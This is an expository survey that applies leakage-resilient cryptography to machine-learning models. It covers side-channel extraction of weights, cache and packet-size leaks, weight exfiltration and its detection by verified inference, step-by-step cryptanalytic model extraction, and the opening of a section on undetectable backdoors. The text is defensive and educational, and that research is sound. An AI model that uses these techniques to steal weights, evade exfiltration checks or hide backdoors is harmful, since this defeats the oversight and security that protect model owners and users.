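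To invert a masked bit, the chip only has to flip one share. Designers can build any circuit from inversion and multiplication, so they can mask any circuit mechanically. Windows on Theory calls a tool that does this a leakage-resilience compiler, and contrasts it with designing a new resilient algorithm for every task. The construction by Ishai and colleagues uses 2t + 1 shares to protect against t probes. For ten probes that is 21 shares, so each multiplication of two bits becomes 441 multiplications, plus the work of combining the results.

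An attacker with two probes can defeat the two-share example by reading a₁ and a₂. Masking also fails in the earlier game, where the attacker chooses the leakage function, because a function that outputs a₁ ⊕ a₂ reveals the secret with one bit of leakage. So the same chip can be secure in one leakage model and completely insecure in another.

The guarantee is that an attacker with t probes sees nothing it could not have simulated using only black-box access. This is enough for a cipher, since the encryption game already covers black-box attackers, but it is much less reassuring for a model.

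### Secrets too large to carry off

Malware on a computer can compute anything from the key, but it may not be able to send out much data without someone noticing. The bounded retrieval model takes advantage of this by making the key enormous. For example, two people could share a random key of 1 TB. To encrypt a message, the sender picks 500 random positions in the shared key, hashes the bits at those positions into an ordinary short key, and sends the list of positions along with the ciphertext.

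Suppose malware has already sent out 100 GB, a tenth of the key. If it copied the first tenth exactly, the thief would know one position in ten, guess the others, and be right 55% of the time. The malware can do better by sending a compressed approximation of the whole key that is right at about 68% of positions. Even then, the thief has to get all 500 bits right, which has a probability of about 2⁻²⁷⁴.

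Alwen and colleagues stress that the huge key should increase only the amount of storage honest users need. Users read a few hundred bits of the key per message, and their messages and computations stay about as small as usual.

### What is the secret in a model?

A leakage claim about a model could concern its weights, its users' inputs or its training data. These differ from a cryptographic key, and from each other, in how much of the secret an attacker needs and in whether the owner can repair a leak.

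| Secret | What is enough for the attacker | Can the owner replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Usually the whole key | Yes, cheaply |
| Weights | Roughly correct values | Only with a new model, and the stolen one still works |
| A user's input | Often just the topic | No |
| Training data | One record, or the fact that it was included | No; retraining doesn't recall copies of the old model |

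A model usually still works well if every weight is slightly wrong, whereas a key that is right at 68% of positions is useless. Developers rely on this tolerance when they round weights to make models cheaper to run. A guarantee that a thief gets at most half the bits of the weights therefore offers little protection, because the leading half of each number may be all the thief needs. A better definition would say that the thief wins by rebuilding a model that performs nearly as well as the original on a stated task. The baseline would be the best model the thief could build without the leak, perhaps from public weights.

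Refreshing also works less well for weights. A chip can split its weights into new random shares before every run, which stops an attacker with a few probes from combining measurements taken at different times. It could also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the model's answers. But a freely chosen leakage function could combine the shares, sort the neurons into a standard order, and output the next bit of the weights in each period. The refreshed keys of Brakerski and colleagues resist this attack because no efficient program can turn them all back into the same key.

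The second major difference is that a model's intended output leaks information. Masking ensures that an attacker with probes learns no more than an ordinary customer could, but an ordinary customer can already learn about training records from the model's answers and use those answers to copy the model. A mild version of this problem sometimes arises with keys. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* mentions protocols that deliberately reveal part of a key, and their designers can count that part towards the leakage limit. A model's total leakage, however, would keep growing for as long as it answers questions.

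### Measuring a chip while it runs a model

The usual way to read weights from a chip is correlation power analysis. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace of the chip's power use each time. For each candidate value of a weight, the attacker multiplies the candidate by each input and counts the 1s in the binary result, because the number of 1s affects how much power the chip draws. The right candidate is usually the one whose counts best match the traces. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) attacked a very small network this way. They tested 401 candidates for each weight and needed only a few hundred traces.

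Shuffling makes the chip do its multiplications in a new random order on every run, so the attacker no longer knows which part of a trace belongs to which weight. Earlier software versions leaked the order because the standard shuffling algorithm chooses each position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder, and the power used in the division reveals the numbers involved.

The new version hides the remainder. Suppose the chip has to choose one of seven positions and draws the random number 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

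1. It multiplies 20 by a secret number, 3, and adds a random multiple of 7.
2. It divides by 7 and gets the remainder 4. An attacker may be able to read this 4, but it doesn't reveal the position.
3. It multiplies 4 by a second secret number, 5, which cancels the 3 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. This step uses only additions, comparisons and subtractions, and ends with 6.

With this protection, the attack failed to recover the size or digits of a weight from 50,000 traces. It did recover the sign, though Puškáč and colleagues suspect this was because most of the values in the test were positive. The protection adds 4% to 10% to the running time of an unprotected network. Compared with ordinary shuffling, it adds 4% for layers of 100 neurons and 0.49% for layers of 1,000. An attacker can still easily see the number of layers and neurons in the traces.

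Masking adds far more overhead. Puškáč and colleagues cite a fully masked network with 3.5 times the latency and 5.9 times the chip area. Its designers later developed a more efficient version, which other researchers broke by exploiting heat-induced power leakage. The proof for masking assumes an attacker who reads a limited number of separate wires, so it doesn't cover a physical effect that depends on several shares at once.

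Shuffling has no such proof, and one failed attack doesn't rule out better ones. Engineers therefore also test for leakage directly. They record traces for two groups of inputs and check, at each moment, whether the power differs between the groups. The standard test compares the two averages and reports a leak if a statistic called t exceeds 4.5. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, argue that protected chips may leak in ways that change the spread of the measurements without moving the average much. They use the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares whole distributions. With n traces in each group, it is

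A² = (1/n²) × Σ (2nMᵢ − ni)² / (i(2n − i)), summed over i from 1 to 2n − 1,

where Mᵢ is the number of the i smallest measurements that come from the first group. If the groups are alike, Mᵢ is close to i/2 and every term is close to zero. A threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm rate as the standard test, about 6.8 in a million at each moment.

They tried both tests on the 2025 shuffling method, which two of them had helped to design, using a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one representative setting with 25,000 traces per group, the standard test detected no leaks and the new one detected leaks at three moments. That result alone is weak evidence, because they tested 108,300 moments and should expect about 0.7 false alarms even from a chip that leaks nothing.

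More worryingly, Mikulec and colleagues then recovered the exponent of one weight, which fixes the weight's size to within a factor of two. They multiplied together the power readings at two moments that the new test had picked out, then ran a correlation attack on 50,000 traces. The same attack failed at the moments that the standard test ranked highest. But this was only one exponent, and the range of weights they assumed allowed just 14 possible values, so a blind guess would have been right 7% of the time. The attack is a good reason to distrust the standard test when it finds no leakage, but it falls well short of copying a shuffled network.

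Power measurements can also reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) ran membership inference without seeing any of the model's answers. Their attacker can submit a record to the device and measure the device's power use, and has an identical device and similar data. The attacker trains four models on that data, measures their power use on records that were and were not in their training sets, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of power trace apart. The most useful part of a trace comes near the end, when the model produces its answer.

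The best AUC was 0.907, on a network trained on 2,000 small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 20% of the training set's members. That network had mostly memorised its training images, classifying 94% of them correctly but only 19% of new ones. On a digit classifier that was right for 92% of new images, the AUC was 0.62 and the attack identified 1.4% of members, hardly better than the 1% expected by chance. Hiding a model's answers doesn't make it private, but this attack reveals little about the training data of a model that generalises well.

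Attackers don't always need physical access to the hardware. Sanjaya and Mishra cite attacks that recovered a model's architecture using the power-monitoring tools built into ordinary processors and graphics cards. In *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) warns that even when a chip computes on encrypted data, someone eavesdropping on it may be able to extract the model's weights.

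### Packet sizes, timing and shared caches

Most chat services stream a reply in small pieces as the model produces it, so the message sizes and timings that encryption leaves visible reveal more than they would if the reply were sent all at once. If every word travels in its own packet, an eavesdropper sees the reply "You probably have diabetes" as packets of 3, 8, 4 and 8 characters, each with a fixed overhead. Many sentences fit that pattern, but a long reply gives the eavesdropper hundreds of lengths and delays, which may be enough to tell a medical conversation from a legal one.

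For a streamed reply, the leakage function outputs the packet sizes and times. In the standard encryption game, the adversary has to submit two messages of equal length. Here it would have to submit two replies with the same packet sizes and times, so a proof in this modified game doesn't protect a user whose reply can be recognized from those sizes and times.

If the provider pads every packet to the same size and sends packets at fixed intervals, the eavesdropper learns only how many packets there were. Sending several words at a time also reduces the leak, but makes the reply less immediate. Random padding protects less, because its effect averages out over many similar replies.

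Shared caches leak information to other customers. A server can store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, one of them can submit a guess and learn from the delay whether somebody else recently sent the same text. Each guess reveals about one bit, so the attack is impractical for recovering an unknown essay but dangerous when the text is a standard form with one blank. If the blank is one of 1,000 diagnoses, 1,000 guesses are enough. With two such blanks, a cache that stores prompts in small pieces lets the attacker guess one blank at a time, which takes at most 2,000 guesses instead of a million.

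Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this. The provider loses some of the savings from caching but can still share the prompt beginnings that are the same for everyone, such as its own standing instructions.

### How long it takes to steal the weights

The weights of a large model resemble the huge key in the bounded retrieval model. If the weights take up 1 TB and the attacker can send out 10 GB a day without being noticed, a full copy takes 100 days, and the defenders have that long to find the intruder.

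Compression shortens the time needed to steal the weights. Unlike a random key, weights can be compressed without losing information, and a thief doesn't need an exact copy. After 16-fold compression, the thief has to move 62.5 GB, which takes about six days. With 100-fold compression, it takes one day.

Adding random data to the weights wouldn't slow a thief, who would leave it behind. A huge key works because honest users might need any part of it, and no one can predict which. The daily limit also has to cover the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, a theft that could finish before anyone has time to react.

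A strict limit on outgoing data also makes it hard to run a service. Rinberg and colleagues note that data centres often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with honest users, so a limit of 10 GB would block those users too. They suggest restricting how much hidden information the traffic can carry, rather than the amount of traffic.

### Verified inference as a defence

The method works because a language model's random choices are repeatable. The model picks each token using numbers generated from a short random seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token it should have picked. Rounding differences sometimes change the result, but only about 2% of tokens in the experiments had more than one plausible value. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random sample of replies. It can check all the tokens of a finished reply at once, which is several times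 faster than generating the reply.

Rinberg and colleagues define the threat as a game.

1. The adversary prepares two algorithms, a sender inside the data centre and a receiver outside.
2. The challenger draws a random string X of n bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed.
3. The sender sees both and writes a reply.
4. The checker examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the adversary loses.
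5. The receiver gets the reply and, in the harder version for the defender, the seed as well. The adversary wins if the receiver outputs X.

The adversary's advantage is its success rate minus 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of guessing X blindly. A checker is (α, ε)-secure if it flags honest replies with probability at most α and no adversary has an advantage above ε.

If the checker accepts only S different replies, a reply can leak at most log₂ S bits of hidden information. For a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a free choice of token carries 17 bits, so a 500-token reply could carry 8,500 bits. If the checker accepts only one token at 98% of positions and either of two at the rest, the same reply can carry about 10 bits.

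The theorems are less impressive than this example. The most general one covers a checker that accepts replies with an average surprise of up to τ bits per token, and it limits hidden information to τ bits per token. But its bound on false alarms falls below 1 only if τ is above log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is 17 bits in the example. At that point the leakage limit is no better than having no checker. A second theorem gives roughly the 10 bits in the example, if the receiver doesn't know the seed and the sender has little time to search for convenient replies. A third theorem is meant to be stronger than the second, but for the same values its printed formula allows 0.86 bits per token, about 40 times as much, so the formula probably contains an error.

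The practical case therefore rests on measurements. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 500 ordinary chat prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the tokens that passed the check could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked text could. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of daily traffic would therefore take over 200 days instead of one.

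The 200-day estimate holds only if the weights can't be compressed. Compressing them 16-fold would cut it to 12 or 13 days, which is still enough time to investigate but leaves a much smaller margin.

The false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as both 1% and 0.01%. At 1% of tokens, an honest 500-token reply has five flagged tokens on average. At 0.01%, about one in 20 such replies has any. A busy service can't investigate every flagged token at either rate, so it has to combine them by user, machine or period. Rinberg and colleagues leave that choice to the operator because they don't know how an attacker would spread out the theft.

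The guarantee also requires that the checking server and its logs be trustworthy and that the attacker be unable to predict which replies the server will check. The game excludes timing, caches and power use, so it doesn't cover an attacker who hides information in the delays between packets. It also excludes a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The largest gap may be in the test prompts. A real thief could choose prompts and settings that give the model many nearly equal choices. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase the leakage, but they didn't measure how much.

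### A checklist for leakage claims

A leakage claim should specify the secret, the channel, how much leaks per use, what the owner refreshes, and what remains secure afterwards. The table lists these for the shuffled chip and for verified inference.

| Part of the claim | Shuffled network on a chip | Hosted model with verified inference |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The weights, but not the architecture | A working copy of the weights |
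| Channel | Power use, measured by someone holding the device | The text of replies, but not their timing |
| Bits per use | No proven limit | Under 0.5% of what the text could carry, measured on ordinary prompts |
| Refresh | A new random order for every run; the weights stay the same | None, so leaks add up until the weights are out of date |
| What remains secure | The digits of a weight, against the attacks tried so far with 50,000 traces | A full copy, for about 12 days at 1,000 GB of traffic a day after 16-fold compression |

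The third row is often the hardest to fill in. Each trace that Mikulec and colleagues recorded has 120,000 readings. Even at one byte per reading, that is 960,000 bits, while the 784 weights in the calculation take up only 25,088. A limit on the length of the leakage would therefore fail, although most of the trace is noise or unrelated to the weights. Brakerski and colleagues note that their proofs still work under the weaker condition that the key remains hard enough to guess after the leak. For a chip, an engineer has to estimate that difficulty from measurements, and a better attack can prove the estimate wrong. UCL Crypto Group's *Leakage Resilient Crypto Overview* (2011) listed limited leakage among the assumptions whose fit with practical attacks was still an open question.

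## Can a model be copied from its answers?

An attacker who can only query a small neural network can recover almost all of its weights. Cryptographers developed these attacks because the problem resembles breaking a cipher. No published attack has recovered a whole large language model this way, but researchers have recovered the final layer of two commercial models. A rival who doesn't need the weights can instead train an imitation on the model's answers.

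*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes model extraction as a chosen-plaintext attack on an unusual cipher. The weights correspond to the key, the attacker's inputs to the plaintexts and the network's outputs to the ciphertexts. A network also alternates linear layers with a simple nonlinear function, much as a block cipher such as AES alternates linear steps with small nonlinear ones called S-boxes. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be "deeply surprising" if networks, whose designers never considered such attacks, resisted them.

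Encryption and model extraction differ in what counts as a break. An attacker wins the encryption game by telling two encryptions apart, even without learning any of the key. A model's answers are supposed to differ visibly from one question to the next, so an attacker has to recover weights or build a copy of the model. A good enough copy also gives a black-box attacker white-box access, which makes adversarial examples much easier to find.

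### What counts as a copy

Exact extraction means recovering the same weights, which queries alone can't do because different weights can give the same answers. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any answer. In the networks discussed below, neither does multiplying everything going into a neuron by 10 and dividing everything coming out by 10.

The most an attacker can achieve is functionally equivalent extraction, which means a copy that gives the same answers. Carlini and colleagues call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if, for a random input x from that set,

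Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the error allowed in the copy's output, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed that error. This ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

Approximate extraction requires only that the copy perform the task about as well as the original. If the original mistakes a wolf for a dog, a functionally equivalent copy has to make the same mistake, while an approximate copy is more accurate if it doesn't. The baselines also differ greatly, because an attacker who makes no queries has practically no chance of producing a functionally equivalent copy, but a public model may already be a decent approximate one.

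### Reading the weights of one neuron

The attacks work on networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the result. The whole network is a linear function of its input as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its slope changes only where one does.

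Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and one of its neurons contributes 2 × ReLU(3a − b + 1) to the output. The attacker doesn't know any of these numbers.

1. **Find the switch.** The attacker holds b at 0 and measures the slope at a = −1 and a = 1. It is 0 at the first point and 6 at the second, so the neuron switches somewhere in between. Halving the interval 20 times locates the switch at a = −1/3 to within two millionths.
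2. **Measure the change in slope.** Just above the switch, raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06, and raising b by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. Just below, neither has any effect. The slope has changed by (6, −2).
3. **Read off the weights.** The ratio of 6 to −2 is the ratio of the neuron's weights, 3 to −1.
4. **Work out the bias.** At the switch, the number going into ReLU is exactly 0. With weights 3 and −1, this means 3 × (−1/3) − 0 + bias = 0, so the bias is 1.

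The attacker now knows 3a − b + 1 up to a constant factor. A positive factor doesn't matter, because 2 × ReLU(3a − b + 1) is the same function as ReLU(6a − 2b + 2).

Other neurons don't change the measured difference. If they add slopes of 5 and 4 near this point, the attacker measures (5, 4) on one side of the switch and (11, 2) on the other, and the difference is still (6, −2). But they prevent the attacker from determining the sign, because the neuron could be active on the second side and add (6, −2) there, or be active on the first side and add (−6, 2) there. So the neuron could be 2 × ReLU(3a − b + 1) or 2 × ReLU(−3a + b − 1).

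In the first layer, the attacker can usually tell on which side of its threshold a neuron is off. The attacker chooses an input that shifts the neuron's weighted sum to one side of the threshold without changing the sums of the layer's other neurons. If the network's output doesn't change, the neuron is off on that side. This works when the layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs.

### Signs and deeper layers

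Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and signs, they can calculate what the second layer receives for any input. They can then attack the second layer as if it were the first layer of a smaller network.

But the attacker cannot feed arbitrary numbers to the second layer. The first layer never outputs a negative number, and on a typical input about half its neurons output 0, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial measurements from several inputs. Changing one neuron's value while keeping the rest of its layer fixed also becomes difficult, so the simple test for signs fails. Carlini and colleagues instead tried every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, as many as there are keys for the strongest version of AES.

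Measurement errors also grow with depth. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could ruin the third completely. They added a step that doubles the number of correct digits before the attack moves to the next layer.

The largest network they copied recognises handwritten digits and has 100,480 weights and a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). Copying it took under an hour and about 3 million (2²¹·⁵) queries, or about 30 per weight. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003 (2⁻²⁵). They also copied a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 weights, using about 370,000 queries.

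Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues removed the search over signs in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), presented at EUROCRYPT 2024. Their attacker looks for a small change to the input that changes the target neuron's value a lot and the others in its layer only a little. The large change passes through to the output if the neuron is active, but ReLU blocks it if the neuron is off. A single comparison of the two cases can mislead, so the attacker repeats it at 200 points where the neuron switches. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. On a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights, the attack found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

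However, that experiment covered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that it assumed the attacker had already recovered everything else by the 2020 method, which in practice failed beyond the third layer. They found that it failed because in deeper layers the attacker often has too few independent equations to determine a neuron's weights, and can mistake a neuron in a later layer for one in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. The attack reached much deeper than earlier ones, but its copy was much less faithful than the 2020 one.

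### When the service returns only a label

Many services return a label such as "dog" or "car" but hide the scores behind it, so the attacker can't measure slopes. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues instead use the shape of the boundary between labels (*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, 2024, presented at EUROCRYPT 2025).

1. The attacker takes an input with the label "dog" and one with the label "car", and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point where the label changes.
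2. The attacker follows the boundary from there. It is flat as long as no neuron switches, so a bend means that one has.
3. The attacker measures the direction of the flat piece on each side of the bend. In three dimensions the two pieces meet in a line, and this line lies in the plane where the neuron switches.
4. The attacker finds a second bend that belongs to the same neuron. Many planes contain one line, but normally only one contains both, and its direction gives the neuron's weights up to a factor.
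5. To find the sign, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The walk tends to be shorter on the active side, where the neuron adds to the changes that reach later layers.

The last step relies on a statistical tendency. If the active side gives the shorter walk only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000 pairs of walks to be 99% sure of the sign.

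Carlini and colleagues tested this on a network with 935,370 weights and four hidden layers, which sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. They recovered every sign, and usually got the weights right to 18 or more binary digits. They assumed the attacker had perfectly recovered all earlier layers, and they computed the boundary's direction from the model's own weights, so the test didn't rely on labels alone. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which they estimated at weeks for a simple implementation.

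Researchers also dispute whether the attack runs in polynomial time, as stated in its title. The attacker has to observe every neuron switching between on and off. A neuron that is off for only one input in a billion looks always on to an attacker who makes a million queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained networks of 20 layers and found that the least frequently switching neurons switched exponentially less often in deeper layers. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing, but missing one that is always on leaves an error in the next layer that collecting more bends doesn't remove.

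Ito and colleagues also propose a repair, cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always on acts as a linear function, because ReLU never cuts it off, so its effect passes straight into the next layer. The attacker can recover its weights from the inputs at which neurons in the next layer switch on or off. If several neurons in a layer are always on, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the model's answers. The copy goes wrong only when a neuron classified as always on or always off changes state. If there are 20 such neurons and each changes state on one input in a million, the copy is right on at least 99.998% of inputs.

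The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that the attack misses any neuron that doesn't help shape the boundary, but they expected this to be very unlikely in a normally trained network. The evidence from 20-layer networks shows that a related problem, neurons that rarely switch, becomes serious with depth, but it doesn't contradict the results on four layers. Ito and colleagues describe their own attack and the original as entirely theoretical because both assume noise-free measurements.

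*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) gave a complete label-only attack on trained networks. It replaced the walks with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected, so finding signs usually needs no extra queries. About 50 bends per neuron are enough to get most signs right. The attack copied four networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer, using about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six.

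The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random noise, and a network may give most noise the same label, so agreement alone would be weak evidence. But Ito and colleagues also compared the weights directly and found that they had recovered every neuron active on more than 1% of random inputs, with errors below 10⁻⁵.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | What the experiment covered |
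|---|---|---|---|
| CRYPTO 2020 | Exact output | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 weights | The whole attack |
| EUROCRYPT 2024 | Exact output | 8 hidden layers, about 1.2 million weights | Signs only |
| EUROCRYPT 2025 | Label | 4 hidden layers, 935,370 weights | Each layer separately, given the earlier ones |
| EUROCRYPT 2026 (Liu and colleagues' attack) | Exact output | 8 hidden layers, up to about 25,000 weights | The whole attack |
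| September 2026 | Label | 6 hidden layers, about 14,000 weights | The whole attack |

The two experiments with around a million weights were the only ones that skipped part of the attack. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to group the bends, which may narrow the size gap between these experiments and the complete attacks. Comparing every pair among a million bends takes about 500 billion comparisons, whereas the computation needed for the new method grows on average only in proportion to the number of bends.

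Chen and colleagues also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, meaning one that applies the same few weights to every part of an image. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) used only labels to copy convolutional networks of a slightly different kind, and the copies' predictions matched the originals' in every test.

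### Why a cipher resists

The designers of a block cipher choose its linear steps so that any change to the input quickly reaches many S-boxes. The smallest change an attacker can make is to flip one input bit, and after a few rounds of AES, that changes about half the bits of the intermediate result.

A network accepts real numbers, so the attacker can make a change so small that no neuron switches. The output then responds in exact proportion:

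f(x + d) = f(x) + F·d,

where d is the change and F holds the network's slopes near x. Ito and colleagues identify this as one of the main reasons the attacks are feasible. Near a switch, a single neuron accounts for the whole change in F, even if it is several layers deep. Nothing comparable happens in a well-designed cipher.

A model's owner can't simply use a cipher's design. No efficient attacker can predict a pseudorandom function's next output from its earlier ones. A network with that property couldn't recognise dogs, because a useful classifier has to treat similar pictures alike, so each answer gives some information about others. A useful network isn't necessarily easy to copy, since it could be predictable enough to do its job and still hide the details of its weights, but nobody designs networks to do this.

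### How much of a language model can an attacker recover?

A language model with 400 billion weights is about four million times larger than the largest network in the table that anyone copied from start to finish. The attacks also assume a known architecture, precise arithmetic and arbitrary real-valued inputs. A language model takes tokens, so a customer can't make an arbitrarily small change to a prompt. Most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their attack doesn't extend to smooth functions, which have no sharp bend to find.

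Work on smaller networks is already relaxing some of these assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know, and cites an attack by Asselineau and colleagues on other nonlinear functions.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used a different method to recover the final layer of two commercial OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. If there are 1,024 internal numbers and 50,000 tokens, every answer is a list of 50,000 scores computed from just 1,024 numbers. If the attacker collects 2,000 lists, only 1,024 will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent lists reveals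 the model's width, and the lists also determine the layer's weights, up to a change of internal coordinates.

The widths were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. Nobody had recovered exact information about models in commercial use before, but the attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

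### Distillation

A rival who wants a competing product has an easier option, distillation. They send ordinary prompts to the model, collect the answers, and train their own model (the student) to imitate them. This requires no knowledge of the architecture, no special inputs and no precise scores. Collecting 10 million answers of 500 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total, would cost $50,000 at a price of $10 per million tokens. The number of answers needed depends on the task and on how good the student already is.

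The student is an approximate copy at best. Training involves random choices, so even two models trained on the same data end up with different weights. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Jagielski and colleagues that training-based methods are fundamentally limited in achieving functional equivalence. A student may match the original on common questions and differ on unusual ones. Such a copy is good enough for a competing product but less useful for finding the original's particular weaknesses.

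A provider may struggle to prove that a rival distilled its model, because the model's answers also appear on public web pages, where a developer may collect them unintentionally. If the provider has kept its replies, it could use membership inference to test whether the rival's model was trained on them as a collection. But Banaei and colleagues' test for collections relied on comparing the model with an almost identical one, and the provider would have no such model to compare with the rival's.

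### Do any defences work?

The simplest defence is to reveal less in each answer. Rounding the scores makes slopes harder to measure, but it can't protect a classifier better than hiding the scores altogether. An attack that works on labels also works on rounded scores, because the attacker can look at which score is highest and ignore the rest. Rounding can produce ties, but the service still has to choose a label. A model that returns a single rounded score still has boundaries, such as the one where the score changes from 0.12 to 0.13, and the attacker can find them by halving distances.

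Hiding the scores makes copying take many more queries. The 2020 attack needed about 30 queries per weight, while the 2026 label-only attack needed almost 400,000 per weight even on its shallower networks. This comparison is rough because the networks were different. A better attack could also reduce the number of queries needed. Li and colleagues conclude that hiding the scores is not enough on its own to protect the networks they studied if the attacker knows the architecture.

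Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence that changes how the developer trains the network, and presented it as the first against cryptanalytic model extraction. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on it. Ciphers developed through the same cycle of proposals and attacks before cryptographers had exact definitions of security.

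A provider can also look for suspicious queries. The attacks on ReLU networks should be easy to notice, since they use long runs of nearly identical inputs that look nothing like real pictures. An attacker can make these queries less obvious by spreading them over many accounts and mixing them with ordinary traffic. Distillation can use ordinary prompts, which may not look suspicious.

Some owners add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's behaviour that helps identify it later. Li and colleagues found that watermarks survived in their copies, so a watermark might help an owner prove theft but doesn't prevent it. They also found that a thief could add a hidden trigger to the copy without erasing the watermark. A customer who checked the watermark could then mistake a tampered copy for the genuine model.

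Rate limits have the clearest effect on how long an attack takes. At 10,000 queries a day, one account would need about 300 days for the 3 million queries of the 2020 attack, and over 1,400 years for the 5.3 billion of the more efficient label-only attack. With 1,000 accounts, the first would take about seven hours and the second about a year and a half. A limit therefore works only if the provider can stop one person from opening many accounts.

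A strict limit on the total number of queries does come with a proof, for exact copying. Suppose each answer is one of k possibilities and the attacker makes q queries. There are at most kᑫ possible sequences of answers, and each leads the attacker to one guess. If the model is equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ different ones, then

Pr[attacker recovers the model] ≤ kᑫ / 2ⁿ.

Like Shannon's result on short keys, this holds however much computing power the attacker has. But the limit is weak. For the smaller networks in the 2026 attack, with ten labels and 32 bits per weight, it rules out exact copying only with fewer than about 130,000 queries, and the attack used 40,000 times as many. Trained weights are also far from random, and an attacker doesn't need to recover every bit.

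For a language model with 400 billion weights of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 376 billion tokens of text. If the weights were random, a provider could keep every customer below that total and prove that none of them could copy the weights exactly. The rival who bought 5 billion tokens for distillation would have used little more than 1% of that total.

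## What can a dishonest trainer hide in a model?

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns a model that does well on the bank's own test cases, but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example and prove that the company can hide such a backdoor from any auditor with realistic computing power. The result depends heavily on what the auditor can see and on the kind of network.

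In this threat model, the attacker controls all of training and can later submit inputs like any other customer. The attacker wins if it can reverse decisions of its choice while the bank cannot tell the model from an honestly trained one.

### Subverted key generators

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how the maker of a key generator could use cryptography to hide a backdoor in it. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. A backdoored generator picks one prime, encrypts it under the manufacturer's public key, and picks the other prime so that the leading digits of the product are that encryption. The user gets a working key whose leading digits look random to everyone except the manufacturer, who can decrypt them to recover the first prime.

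Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, had a related weakness. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its later output from a short stretch of earlier output. Researchers pointed this out in 2007, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 made the weakness look deliberate.

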